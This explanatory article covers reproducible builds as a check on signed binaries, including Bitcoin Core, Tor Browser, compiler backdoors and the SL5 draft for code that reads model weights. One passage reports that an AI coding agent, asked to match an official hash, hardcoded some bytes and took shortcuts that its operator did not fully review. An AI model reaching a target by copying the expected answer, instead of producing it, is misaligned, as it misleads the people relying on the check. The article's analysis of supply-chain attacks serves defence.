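# Reproducible builds as an independent check on what signed binaries contain

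## Signatures, builds and the code that reads model weights

Reproducible builds let outsiders check whether a published program came from its published source code. Several parties compile the same source on their own machines and compare the resulting files. If the files match bit for bit, nobody has to trust any one of those machines. Free-software projects developed the practice for programs such as operating systems, browsers and Bitcoin wallets. It also matters for the security of AI companies. The *weights* of a frontier model are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. To use the model, a company has to pass those numbers in readable form through a lot of software, much of which somebody else compiled.

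### From source code to a signed file

Programmers write source code, which is text that people can read and processors cannot run. Four steps lie between that text and the file a user downloads:

1. A compiler translates the source into machine instructions, and a linker joins the pieces with ready-made libraries. Compilers, linkers and their helper programs make up the *toolchain*.
2. The toolchain writes out an *artifact*, meaning a file for distribution: a program, a library, an installable package or a disk image. The *builder* is the person or machine whose output the publisher will sign and distribute.
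3. A hash function reduces the artifact to a short fingerprint, its *hash*. The widely used function SHA-256 gives 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash beyond recognition, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.
4. The publisher signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file.

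The signature covers the file as it stood at step 4. Suppose an intruder controls the build machine and uses it to add instructions to the program at step 1. Reviewers find nothing wrong because the source code is unchanged, and nobody steals the signing key. The publisher unknowingly signs the altered file, and every customer's computer correctly reports a valid signature. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders reached their victims through a properly signed update of this kind.

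*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes how attackers early in 2026 exploited a compromised dependency in the automated build pipeline of LiteLLM, a library that programs use to call many different language models. They published a backdoored release that stole cloud credentials and login keys. A pipeline compromised in this way still issues valid signatures, because the legitimate build system did produce the file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) makes the same point about compressed model files, which a dishonest publisher can validly sign even if they contain a backdoor. To tie an output to its input, somebody has to redo the computation and compare the results.

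### What counts as reproducible

A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions gets bit-for-bit identical artifacts. This is the usual definition, and it comes from *Definitions*, a page by the Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates this work across free-software communities. "Source code" normally means one exact revision. The "build environment" covers the libraries the program depends on, their versions, and any settings that affect the output. The distributor specifies all of this, along with which output files must match. These include programs and disk images, but usually not build logs.

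The definition allows a project to prescribe exact compiler and library versions. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* calls it unfeasible to require the same bytes from every compiler, since compilers get better at optimising from one version to the next. Reproducible Builds' *Adding build variance* lists things that should not affect the output: the date, the language settings, the speed and load of the machine, its number of processor cores, its host name, the user's name and the directory in which the build runs. Building twice on one's own computer is therefore a weak test. For example, a program that embeds the host name comes out the same both times but differs when built on a machine with another host name.

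Reproducible builds protect users only if someone, called a *rebuilder*, compiles the same source separately and compares the result with the distributed artifact. *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), therefore uses a separate term, "verified reproducible build", for a result that someone has independently reproduced. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) adds that an outsider who starts with only the published artifact must be able to find out which source and environment to use. Without that information, nobody outside a company can check its builds, even if they are perfectly repeatable.

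Inexpensive hardware can be enough for rebuilding. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) describes a rebuilder for the Arch Linux operating system that runs at Hochschule Luzern, a Swiss university, on a refurbished desktop PC with 16 GB of memory. The paper still lists the lack of independent verifiers as a key open issue.

### Why honest builds differ

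Compiling the same source code with the same compiler often produces different files, mostly for mundane reasons. The table draws on *Nix* (2026), which categorizes the common causes, and on the documentation of the Reproducible Builds project.

| Cause | How it gets into the artifact | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The instruction `__DATE__` in the C language inserts the day of compilation; ZIP and TAR archives store a time for each file | Take the date from the source |
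| Build paths | The instruction `__FILE__` inserts the source file's location on the builder's disk | Use one fixed directory, or strip the path |
| File order | The operating system lists a directory in no guaranteed order, and the tool takes files as they come | Sort the names first |
| Parallelism | Several tasks run at once, and the tool records results in order of completion | Put the results in a fixed order |
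| Random identifiers | A tool labels the build, or a part of it, with a random number | Derive the label from fixed input, such as the file name |

How often each cause appears depends on the kind of software. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) analysed 954 comparison reports on Docker images, which bundle a program with the parts of an operating system it needs. Filesystem metadata such as timestamps differed in all of them, file order in 78% and system logs in 43%. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) studied packages from Nix, a package manager, and found that embedded environment variables accounted for 2.2% of the unreproducible packages and build identifiers for another 2.2%. The environment variable was typically one that holds the number of processor cores on the build machine.

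These differences are harmless, but they matter because a hash comparison only shows whether two files are identical, so a stray date causes a mismatch just as a backdoor would. A person could inspect the differences with a tool called diffoscope, but security would then depend on that person noticing one hostile change among many harmless ones.

A two-line C program is enough to show the problem:

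```c
#include <stdio.h>
int main(void) { puts("Built " __DATE__ " " __TIME__); }
```

If two people compile this one second apart, they get different files, because each program contains the moment of its own compilation. The fix leaves the source alone and sets a variable for the compiler to read:

```
SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH=1672531200 gcc hello.c -o hello
```

`SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` is a time in seconds since the start of 1970, and 1672531200 is midnight (UTC) on 1 January 2023. According to *Environment Variables* in the GCC manual, the compiler uses this value instead of the current date and time. Both people now get a program that prints 1 January 2023 and 00:00:00. If they use the same compiler version and libraries, and no other difference between their machines affects the output, they get the same hash. U-Boot's *Reproducible builds* uses the same value in its example of building U-Boot,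 a program that starts up small computers.

The specification (Reproducible Builds, 2015) requires that the number used in real builds depend only on the source code, and recommends the time of the last change to that code. For a project in the version-control system Git, `git log -1 --pretty=%ct` prints that time.

Some developers have objected that the variable makes their tools report a false date. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* replies that users can already do this by changing their clocks. Changing the clock would not be enough to make builds match, since a long build reaches its date-stamping steps at slightly different moments each time. The more practical limit is that the variable works only with tools that read it. The compiler GCC has done so since version 7, and Clang since version 16. The variable also does not remove differences caused by paths, file order or random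 numbers.

### How many rebuilders must agree

Once honest builds produce identical output, a user can compare results from several rebuilders. Each rebuilder publishes a *rebuild statement*, a signed record of the hashes it obtained. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, suggest that if the results conflict, the hash reported by more than half of the builders may be the one to trust. A *threshold rule* generalizes this by accepting an artifact only if at least *k* of *n* named rebuilders report its hash.

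Some made-up numbers show what this buys. Take five rebuilders, require three to agree, and suppose that an attacker has a 0.05 probability of compromising each one, independently of the others. The attacker needs three, four or five of them:

P = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116

That is about 0.12%, against 5% for a single builder. (The attacker must also get the bad file to the user, so this is the chance of defeating the check, not of a complete attack.)

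The weak point in the calculation is its assumption that the rebuilders are compromised independently. All five might have downloaded the same backdoored compiler or fetched their libraries from the same hacked server. Such a *shared failure*, a compromise of something all the rebuilders use, makes them agree on the same bad result. If its probability is 1%, the total risk becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0111, or about 1.1%, and roughly nine tenths of that comes from the shared failure.

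Raising the threshold does not help with that, and it reduces availability. If *n − k* + 1 rebuilders are offline or refuse to report the right hash, the others cannot reach *k* and the release is stuck. In the last column below, each rebuilder is unavailable 5% of the time, again independently.

| Must agree, of 5 | Attacker controls enough | Same, with 1% shared failure | Rebuilders that can block a release | Chance of a blocked release |
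|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 1 | 23% |

Requiring five signatures instead of three nearly eliminates the independent risk, but it barely changes the total risk and blocks nearly a quarter of releases. With numbers close to these, it makes more sense to have rebuilders use different toolchains, suppliers and administrators than to require more signatures.

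The rule as stated ignores disagreement between rebuilders. Even if an attacker controls three of the five rebuilders, the two honest ones still publish a different hash, and anyone who compares the hashes will see the conflict. Detection therefore requires only one honest rebuilder and someone who checks for conflicts, unless the same failure affects all the rebuilders.

No threshold for how many rebuilders must agree can catch a malicious change in the source code, because they would all compile the change and get the same result. Rebuilding only checks that the artifact matches the source, so someone still has to read the source.

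### The code that can read the weights

*Weight-reading code* is any software or firmware that can access a model's unencrypted weights. A company may store the weights encrypted, but before the model can answer a question or train further, software has to decrypt them and load them into accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. From the top down, the code with access on an ordinary machine consists of:

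- the inference or training program, such as the serving engine vLLM or a laboratory's own training scripts;
- the Python libraries that this program loads, PyTorch above all, and everything those libraries load in turn, since code inside one process shares its memory;
- the GPU kernels, small programs that run on the accelerator and multiply the weights with the data, together with libraries that move numbers between accelerators;
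- the driver, through which the host computer controls the accelerator;
- the operating system, which can read the memory of every program it runs;
- the firmware of the accelerator and the host, which starts before the operating system and can undermine it.

A backdoor in any one of these layers may be enough. Some of the layers are also closed source. NVIDIA distributes important parts of its GPU software only as binaries, so outsiders have no source from which to rebuild them.

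Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that companies use in production AI systems. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and pull in 11,508 packages in all, with about 392 million lines of code. That total overstates the amount of code that reads model weights, because the stack includes data pipelines, monitoring and other software that doesn't need to touch them. But it also leaves out closed components. Hundreds of millions of lines are still too many to review by hand, and an operator who wants to keep the weight-reading code small has to do so deliberately.

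### Signed code in the SL5 draft standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a recent attempt to write rules for such code. It is a preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the AI laboratories. Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report, means protection that could plausibly thwart the top-priority operations of the world's most capable states. The draft's threat model is an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with up to $1 billion.

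The draft puts every system that needs direct access to the weights into a *Weight Enclave*, an isolated subnetwork in a single facility, inside a larger network with no outside connection. Control CM-7(5), adapted from the US government's standard catalogue of security controls, blocks all software there except what the organisation has put on a list of exceptions. Code must be tested and signed before it goes on the list. Nobody may use an interactive coding environment inside an enclave. SI-7(15) requires accelerators to check a signature before they execute any code, and SI-7(10) requires them to accept only firmware that the manufacturer signed.

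The draft does not call for reproducible builds or independent rebuilding. The sections where one might expect this cover other topics. SA-11, on developer testing, covers counterfeit detection, component origin, configuration settings and physical inspection. Under SA-20, organisations should keep source code, build scripts and tests for critical components they develop themselves, but the purpose is to allow later maintenance. The two open questions on supply-chain security in Appendix A concern screening data for hostile content.

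The draft's closest requirement is SC-29, which calls for two network encryptors from different suppliers, one behind the other, on every link between facilities, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. This is the same reasoning as the threshold rule, but the draft applies it to encryptors and not to compilers or build machines.

The signature check at the gate of the Weight Enclave can't detect a program that an intruder altered on the build machine before signing, because the program arrives with a valid signature. Tests might catch the change, but a well-designed backdoor can stay inactive until it receives a trigger that no tester thought to supply.

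Two things soften this criticism. First, hardware limits on outgoing bandwidth are supposed to make stealing the weights too slow to be practical, even if malicious code goes unnoticed. That would guard against the worst theft, but not against sabotage inside the enclave or leaks of small secrets such as keys. Second, the draft is openly incomplete. It covers requirements that organisations must plan years ahead and defers many other controls to later versions, which may include reproducible builds. But reproducible builds arguably belong among the requirements that need early planning, since Liu and Tsai describe the work on Debian, a large Linux distribution, as a decade of engineering.

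### Rebuilding code is not retraining weights

In practice, the same check fails on the model itself, because training it again from the same data with the same code gives different weights and so a different hash. Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU runs thousands of operations at once and does not always finish them in the same order, and the tiny differences compound over millions of steps. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines end with different weights because of this effect and because the software can carry out the same operation in different ways.

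If retraining a model produces weights with a different hash, that is not evidence of tampering, because honest runs also produce different hashes. Cost is another obstacle, since few organisations can afford to train a frontier model even once. The hash of a weights file can still be used to confirm that nobody has changed the file since its release, but not to learn how the file was made.

Compiling PyTorch is a different task from training a model with it. Compiling turns source code into machine instructions, and the output can vary because of things like dates and file order. Engineers can remove these sources of variation one by one.

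Some steps that handle weights are also repeatable. Liu and Tsai tested quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to make the file smaller. They took the 200 most-downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, and could assess 198. None included a record of the environment in which the publisher had quantized the model. But in a trial on four of the repositories, 7 of 8 files came out bit-for-bit identical on standard x86 processors once they supplied a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic and, for some models, the exact recipe.

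Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking the deterministic steps of producing a model, such as preparing data and quantizing, separately from the training run. Outsiders would redo the deterministic steps and compare hashes. For the training run, they would have to rely on evidence of which code ran, on which inputs, and under whose control.

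## Bitcoin Core: several builders sign the same hashes

Bitcoin Core is the most widely used software for running a Bitcoin node, and it includes a wallet. A tampered copy could send its owner's coins to a thief, and no bank could reverse the payment. Volunteers have therefore rebuilt the project's releases for more than a decade. Each volunteer compiles the release on their own machine, signs the resulting hashes and publishes them for anyone to compare. A recent example is version 31.0, which *Bitcoin Core v31.0 Released* (Chow, 2026) announced on 21 April 2026.

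### Why the project moved from Gitian to Guix

Before version 22.0, released in 2021, builders used a tool named Gitian, which Tor Browser's developers also adopted. Gitian started a fresh virtual machine with a fixed version of Ubuntu Linux, installed a list of Ubuntu packages and compiled Bitcoin Core inside. All builders worked in practically the same system, so their files matched.

With Gitian, users no longer had to trust any one builder, but every builder still got the compiler from Ubuntu's servers as a finished binary. Users therefore still had to trust Ubuntu, since a break-in there could have affected all the builders at once.

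Guix is a package manager that defines each package, compilers included, as a recipe for building it from source. Bitcoin Core's build script selects one exact revision of these recipes, so every builder gets the same compiler and libraries. The script then compiles in an isolated environment that contains only the listed packages. According to its build guide, Bitcoin Core made the change so that builders can audit and reproduce the toolchain instead of trusting binary downloads.

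### From the source tag to the signed hashes

A release begins when a maintainer attaches a tag, here `v31.0`, to one exact revision of the source code in Git. Each builder then takes these steps:

1. Download that revision and run the script `guix-build`. The script sets `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to the time of the latest commit and compiles the program for each platform the builder has chosen.
2. Run `guix-attest`. This script writes the hashes of the source archive and of all output files into a text file, `noncodesigned.SHA256SUMS`, and signs it with the builder's own PGP key. The signed file is a rebuild statement, which the project calls an attestation.
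3. Submit the file and its signature to guix.sigs, a public repository on GitHub, in a folder that carries the release number and the builder's name.

A bot then posts a table that compares the new hashes with everyone else's. According to Kaburu's *Bitcoin Core Guix Attestation Guide*, a first-hand account of rebuilding v31.0, an equals sign means the hash matches the other builders', and an X means this builder skipped the platform. Any other symbol means a mismatch that somebody should investigate.

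Builders can make the same comparison on their own computers with a script, `guix-verify`. In *guix*, achow101 (2021) proposed an option that takes one builder's list as the reference, so that it is easy to see when one builder disagrees with all the others.

Rebuilding also exposes ordinary faults. In the discussion of Bitcoin Core's *Fix guix build and rc4* (2026), several people reported on 8 April that the third release candidate of v31.0 did not compile in Guix. One of them, svanstaa, got it to work by adding two missing entries to the build environment's definition. Builders then posted hashes for the repaired version.

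### The machine and the time

An ordinary desktop PC can do the builds overnight. The build guide requires 16 GB of free disk space plus 8 GB per platform, which comes to 64 GB for the six Linux and Windows targets in Kaburu's instructions. Kaburu gives 8 GB of memory as the minimum and recommends 16 GB. On an eight-core machine, those six targets take 4 to 8 hours. Other people's builds have been much faster, with one developer reporting an hour and 33 minutes in the discussion of Bitcoin Core's *guix* (2025).

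The macOS version also needs a software development kit from Apple, which contains header files and descriptions of Apple's libraries. Builders check the kit's hash against the one in Bitcoin Core's instructions, and those without the kit leave out the macOS entries. Everyone who builds for macOS uses the same kit, so comparing their results can't expose a problem in it.

The build stays manageable partly because the developers have worked to shrink it. In Bitcoin Magazine's *The Core Issue*, Mike Schmidt, head of the developer-funding organisation Brink, describes how they removed third-party libraries such as OpenSSL over the past decade.

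### Who the signers are

Anyone can take part. Schmidt writes of "dozens of independent builders", some of whom are Bitcoin Core developers and many of whom contribute no code, but he gives no number for any particular release. The signers of v31.0 can be counted in guix.sigs, where each has one folder under `31.0`. One community builder, Kaburu, built on Fedora Linux.

There may be fewer independent people than folders. A newcomer generates a PGP key, submits it in the same pull request as their first rebuild statement, and joins once a maintainer approves. Kaburu's instructions allow a handle in place of a real name, so one determined person could take part under several names. A threshold rule therefore means little unless the user has some reason to think the *n* named rebuilders are separate people.

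Builders also share working methods. Kaburu tells newcomers to build inside a container whose recipe comes from fanquake, a project maintainer. This makes it easier to join, but a compromised recipe would affect everyone who uses it.

The guide also has builders copy their private signing key into that container. Anyone who has tampered with the container then has the key too and can sign whatever they like. In 2021, the developer laanwj described using a more cautious setup, in which one machine builds the files and writes the list of hashes, and a separate machine signs the list. `guix-attest` has an option for this.

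### What a builder's signature claims

In the discussion of *guix* (dongcarl, 2021), the proposal that introduced `guix-attest`, the developer Pieter Wuille argued that builders certify only that particular source code, good or bad, corresponds to particular binaries. A rebuild statement therefore does not endorse the source code.

From this he derived a requirement for what the signed file must contain. In the first version of the script, the hash of the source archive and the hashes of the binaries were in separate files with separate signatures. Only a shortened Git identifier connected them. Wuille described an attack on this design:

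1. The attacker writes a malicious version of the program and keeps making meaningless changes to it until its shortened identifier equals that of an honest version.
2. The attacker submits it as a proposed change and gets honest builders to compile it and sign the hashes. They do nothing wrong, since their signatures do not vouch for the code.
3. The attacker takes the signed hash of the honest source and the signed hashes of the malicious binaries and publishes them together.

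Users would then see genuine signatures that appear to tie the malicious binaries to the honest source. The first step is practical because the shortened identifiers had 12 hexadecimal digits, or 48 bits. A few graphics cards can manage the roughly 2⁴⁸ ≈ 2.8 × 10¹⁴ attempts needed to find a match.

Dongcarl changed the script so that each signed file lists the source hash next to the output hashes. The signature covers the whole file, so combining lines from two files invalidates it.

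### Attaching the Windows and macOS signatures

Windows and macOS warn users about programs that lack a signature from a certificate the system recognises. Only the holder of the certificate's private key can make that signature, so other builders can't reproduce a file that contains it. The project can't share the key with the builders either, because anyone can be a builder (laanwj, 2024).

The solution is to build in two stages. In the first stage, everyone compiles the programs without these signatures and publishes the hashes in `noncodesigned.SHA256SUMS`. Codesigners, the few people with access to the certificates, then sign the Windows and macOS files. Under Bitcoin Core's *guix*, the plan for a 2021 rehearsal, they sign on a separate computer and upload only the signatures to a public repository, bitcoin-detached-sigs. These *detached signatures* are small files that contain the signature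 without the program.

In the second stage, each builder downloads the detached signatures and runs `guix-codesign`, which inserts them into the builder's own copies of the programs. The resulting files should be identical to the official downloads, including the signatures. The builder records the hashes of these files in `all.SHA256SUMS` and signs that list. According to the README in Bitcoin Core's guix.sigs, this second list covers all the binaries on the website.

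A Windows signature covers a hash of the program that leaves out the space where the signature goes, so a signature made on one computer is valid for an identical copy built on another. If the codesigner had signed a program that differed in one instruction, the signature would not be valid for the builders' copies. A dishonest codesigner can refuse to sign, but builders who do the second stage would detect a signature made for a different program.

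For v31.0, the process took less than a week. In *release*, hebasto (2026) posted a log of the second stage for Windows. The log's reference time, by default the time of the latest commit, is 20:55 UTC on 15 April. Codesigners made the signatures about six hours later with a certificate in the name of Bitcoin Core Code Signing LLC. Hebasto attached them by 18 April, and the release followed on 21 April.

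Hebasto posted the log because it contained warnings. A Windows program stores a simple checksum in its header, and in each signed file this checksum no longer matched the contents, although the signature was valid. The developers closed the report in June without making a change. The outdated checksum should not affect the comparison, since every builder who attaches the same signature with the same tool gets the same wrong value.

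Fewer people seem to do the second stage than the first. Kaburu says that most community builders submit only first-stage hashes, and describes the second stage as work for people who hold signing certificates. But according to the README, any builder can attach the detached signatures. Laanwj considers the platform signatures "basically security theater" that Microsoft and Apple force on the project, but without the second stage nobody could check the files that Windows and macOS users install.

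### What a user must do

Bitcoin Core's *Download* describes the check as optional but highly recommended. The user downloads the program, the hash list `SHA256SUMS` and a file with the builders' signatures on that list. On Linux, these commands do the rest:

```
sha256sum --ignore-missing --check SHA256SUMS
git clone https://github.com/bitcoin-core/guix.sigs
gpg --import guix.sigs/builder-keys/*
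gpg --verify SHA256SUMS.asc
```

The first command checks that the downloaded program's hash matches the one on the list. The next two fetch and import the builders' public keys, and the last checks the builders' signatures on the list. The user should then look for "Good signature" next to the names of people they trust, and compare their key fingerprints with copies from another source. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the download could supply fake keys with a fake program.

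Bitcoin Core lets users decide how many signatures are enough. It asks for "a sufficient amount of keys you trust" and recommends choosing a few individuals. Some people just count signatures. In *Stop the GPG verification madness*, a 2022 complaint, ketominer posted a script that accepts a download if it has more than ten good signatures, no matter whose.

The project also has its own verification script, in which the user can name trusted keys and set a minimum number of good signatures. In *verifybinaries*, dplusplus1024 (2026) noticed that untrusted signatures count toward that minimum. If a user names two trusted builders and requires ten signatures, reaching ten does not by itself ensure that the trusted builders are among them, though the user might assume it does. Dplusplus1024 withdrew the proposed correction after concluding that the behaviour was probably intentional. Fanquake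 replied that the script had confused someone for at least the second time in two months, and that the project should make it clearer.

Most users will never do any of this. Schmidt argues that they don't need to, because the builders' work gives every user a basis for confidence. That holds if the website offers everyone a bad file, since the few people who check would soon raise the alarm. But if an attacker sends a bad file to one selected person, only that person's own check can reveal it. Bitcoin Core cannot offer instructions for checking Snap packages, a format for Linux programs, because the Snap tool provides no convenient way to look inside a package.

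### A backdoor that is in no source code

Even if every builder is honest, every hash matches and reviewers have read every line of Bitcoin Core, the compiler could still put a backdoor in the program. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading the compiler's source code as well is not enough to rule this out.

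A compiler is itself a program, and usually an older copy of the same compiler has compiled it. Thompson described a compiler that works roughly like this:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:  add a secret password
    if source is this compiler:      add both of these checks
    translate source as usual
```

The attacker compiles this version once, installs the resulting binary, and then deletes both checks from the source code. Whenever someone uses the installed binary to compile the clean source, the second check inserts both checks into the new binary. The backdoor passes from each version of the compiler to the next without appearing in any source file.

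A backdoored compiler that all builders use is another shared failure. Comparing hashes would reveal the backdoor only if at least one builder used a compiler without it, so Schmidt claims too much in calling reproducible builds the "antidote" to Thompson's attack.

### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler published a test for such backdoors in 2005 and extended it in a 2009 dissertation. He called it *diverse double-compiling*. It uses a second compiler from a different origin to check whether the first one corresponds to its source code.

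Let *s* be the source code of the compiler under test and *A* its binary. Write *A*(*s*) for the file that *A* produces when it compiles *s*. In the simplest case, *A* can reproduce itself, so *A*(*s*) = *A*. This alone proves nothing, because Thompson's infected compiler also reproduces itself. Wheeler therefore takes another compiler, *T*, and compiles twice:

- *B*₁ = *T*(*s*)
- *B*₂ = *B*₁(*s*)

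*B*₁ differs from *A* because *T* translates the source into different machine instructions. But if *T* compiles *s* faithfully, *B*₁ does what the source code *s* specifies, and so does *A* if it is a faithful build of *s*. Given the same input, both must then produce the same output, so *B*₂ = *A*, bit for bit. If *A* contains a backdoor that is missing from *s*, *B*₂ will lack it and the comparison will fail.

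Wheeler applied the method to a real compiler, GCC, with a compiler from Intel in the role of *T*, and got a match.

The test still relies on *T*, but *T* may have bugs or even backdoors, as long as it does not contain one that recognises *s* and inserts the same hidden code that is in *A*. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to infect both compilers in a coordinated way. The test also needs a compiler whose output is reproducible, and it relies on the computer and operating system that run it. As with any rebuild, a match does not rule out malicious code in *s* itself.

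### Starting from 357 bytes

Guix's developers build a compiler from almost nothing instead of testing an existing one. In 2023 they announced that their packages could be traced back to hex0, a 357-byte program that converts hexadecimal text into the corresponding bytes. Guix uses hex0 to build a slightly more capable converter, then an assembler and a very simple C compiler. Several more compilers follow, each able to compile the next, until an old version of GCC can compile a newer one. A toolchain is *bootstrappable* if it can be built up this way from a very small starting point.

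A person can check 357 bytes by hand against the processor's manual, which nobody could do with a modern compiler binary. There is also no earlier compiler binary that could contain Thompson's backdoor.

The build still relies on some trusted binaries. It runs on an existing operating system kernel, which could alter files as programs write them, and on hardware that could do the same. It also needs an existing copy of Guix and a ready-made binary of Guile, the interpreter that carries out the build steps. Finally, it relies on the source code of all the intermediate tools, because malicious code in one of them could spread to everything built later.

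How much Bitcoin Core benefits from this protection depends on how its builders use Guix. The build guide lets them either compile the whole toolchain themselves or save time by downloading *substitutes*, packages that Guix's servers have already compiled. Builders who accept substitutes trust those servers much as Gitian's users trusted Ubuntu's.

Some builders use substitutes and others don't. Kaburu's advice on slow connections deals with substitute downloads that time out, and fanquake mentioned a dependency that failed to build for some of the people who don't use substitutes. If a backdoored substitute changed the final program, the two groups' hashes would differ, and a single builder who compiled everything from source would be enough to reveal it. But the rebuild statements contain only hashes of the source and the outputs, so a user can't tell from them whether any signer of v31.0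 compiled everything from source.

### A second toolchain produces the same hash

All Guix builders follow the same recipes, even if they avoid substitutes. A stronger check would be to compile Bitcoin Core with another project's toolchain and still get the official hash. In May, 0xB10C (2026) reported in *Matching Hashes* that a build with a toolchain from Nix had matched the official hash for one file of v31.0, the x86-64 Linux version of `bitcoind`, which runs a node without a graphical interface. Nix is similar to Guix in design but has its own package definitions, patches and bootstrap binaries.

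0xB10C had started the project three years earlier but lost interest, and another developer made little progress in 2025. 0xB10C then gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and left it running on a powerful virtual machine over the weekend. The agent was told to produce a file with the official hash. It had Nix, the unfinished project, Bitcoin Core's source, the log of a Guix build of v31.0, compiled dependencies from such a build and the Guix repository. It succeeded after using about a week and a half's allowance of a Claude Pro subscription.

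The match cannot be a coincidence, because every byte must be right. Each byte came either from compilation or from a copy of the known answer. At least some were copied. 0xB10C reports that the agent hardcoded a few bytes in places such as the notes of glibc, the standard C library, and replaced a checksum that refers to debugging information. The processor does not execute bytes in either place, so a backdoor there is very unlikely.

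These are only the workarounds that 0xB10C noticed, and 0xB10C did not review the agent's commits, of which there were about 80. At one point the agent worked around a problem on the grounds that a proper repair would take several days. It also had access to libraries that Guix had already compiled. If it used one of those in the build, the match would not be evidence about that part of the program. The repository is public, so a reviewer could check for both, and any remaining hardcoded bytes would show exactly where the two toolchains produce different output.

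If a review finds only harmless substitutions, a matching hash would be good evidence against a Thompson-style backdoor in `bitcoind`, for much the same reason as in Wheeler's test. An infected compiler in Guix would have added instructions that a clean compiler in Nix would not have produced. To get the same hash, the agent would have had to copy those instructions, and the reviewer would see them. A second toolchain therefore reduces the risk of a shared failure, which more signatures from Guix builders cannot do.

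Even so, the two builds would not be fully independent. They use the same source code for Bitcoin Core and much of the same source code for the compiler and libraries. The agent could also see Guix's recipes while it adjusted the Nix build to match. If one of those recipes contained a malicious patch or compiler setting, the agent might have copied it to remove a difference between the builds. A Nix expert who wrote the build without looking at Guix would be less likely to repeat such a fault, but also much less likely to get a matching hash.

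The result also covers very little of the release. Other programs in the same download, such as `bitcoin-cli`, do not match yet, and 0xB10C expects the Windows and macOS versions to take much more work. New releases with changed dependencies may need new adjustments. For now this is a single experiment rather than a regular check, and 0xB10C does not plan to continue it.

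## Tor Browser: two builders compare results before release

Tor Browser is a modified version of Firefox that sends its traffic through Tor, a volunteer-run network that hides who is connecting to whom. Its users include journalists and dissidents whom some governments would like to identify, and a tampered copy could reveal who they are. The Tor Project, the non-profit that develops the browser, made its builds reproducible in 2013 with Gitian, a tool it adopted from Bitcoin's developers.

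### Why one build machine was not enough

The developer Mike Perry spent more than two months on the new build system, and he explained why in the Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part One*. He mainly feared that malware would infect a build machine and reach millions of users in a single, officially signed update. Keeping the machine offline did not reassure him, because the malware Stuxnet and Flame had been designed to reach computers with no network connection. He no longer believed that anyone could keep a signing key or an offline build machine safe from the adversaries Tor faces.

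A developer may have no way to notice that their machine is infected. *Why and How of Reproducible Builds* (Schoen and Perry, 2014) gives an example from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. One version had a security hole because a programmer had written `>` instead of `>=`. Correcting that comparison changes one bit in the compiled program, which is about 500 kB.

Seth Schoen, of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also wrote a demonstration attack, an addition to the Linux kernel that inserts malicious code into source code only when the compiler reads it. Text editors and hashing tools still get the clean source, and no file on the disk changes. A developer could inspect the source on that machine, find nothing wrong and sign a backdoored program in good faith.

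Schoen and Perry also list "coerced" among the reasons a program might not match its source. Suppose an intelligence agency orders a release engineer to add a backdoor during compilation and tell nobody. The backdoor reaches users if the project ships whatever that engineer compiles, but a colleague who compiles the same source and compares hashes will see that the files differ. To prevent this, the agency would have to coerce the colleague as well, or get the backdoor into the public source code, where a reviewer might find it.

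Pressuring one engineer therefore achieves less and carries a greater risk of exposure. This weaker incentive to pressure engineers protects them as well as the users, and the Tor Project's *Tor at the Reproducible Builds Workshop in Athens 2015* lists it among the benefits of reproducible builds. The argument applies to the people who compile the program but not to whoever holds the signing key.

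Perry's original plan, in the Tor Project's May 2013 message *Gitian-based Deterministic Build System for TBB*, went further than having colleagues check each other. He proposed two or three official signers for each release, plus "secret verifiers" with no public connection to the project, so that an attacker couldn't identify them and then hack or threaten them. A verifier who got a different hash would report it anonymously.

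Perry's message proposed that the official signers occasionally test whether anyone else was checking the builds. They would agree on a harmless change, such as an extra space in a configuration file, and wait to see whether anyone reported the mismatch. Many projects assume that someone is checking, and this is a good way to test that assumption.

### Getting Firefox to compile the same way twice

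Tor Project's *Deterministic Builds Part Two* describes the original build. For each operating system, Gitian worked in three stages:

1. Compile Tor itself and the libraries it needs, including OpenSSL.
2. Compile Firefox.
3. Combine the two with browser add-ons and translations into the packages that users download.

All the builds ran on Ubuntu Linux, including those for Windows and macOS. By May 2013, Perry thought he had matching builds for Linux and Windows. In June he reported that computers with different hardware produced different files, even with the same Ubuntu version and virtual machines. Some of the differences were in `libxul.so`, the library that contains most of Firefox.

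File order was one of several causes that needed separate fixes. Sorting the names did not fully solve it, because sort order depends on a computer's language settings. A builder in another country could get a different order, so Perry gave every build the same language setting.

The clock also caused differences between builds. Gitian used a tool called libfaketime to give programs a fixed time, but the milliseconds still varied, and Firefox wrote them into some of its libraries. Perry replaced those values with zeros.

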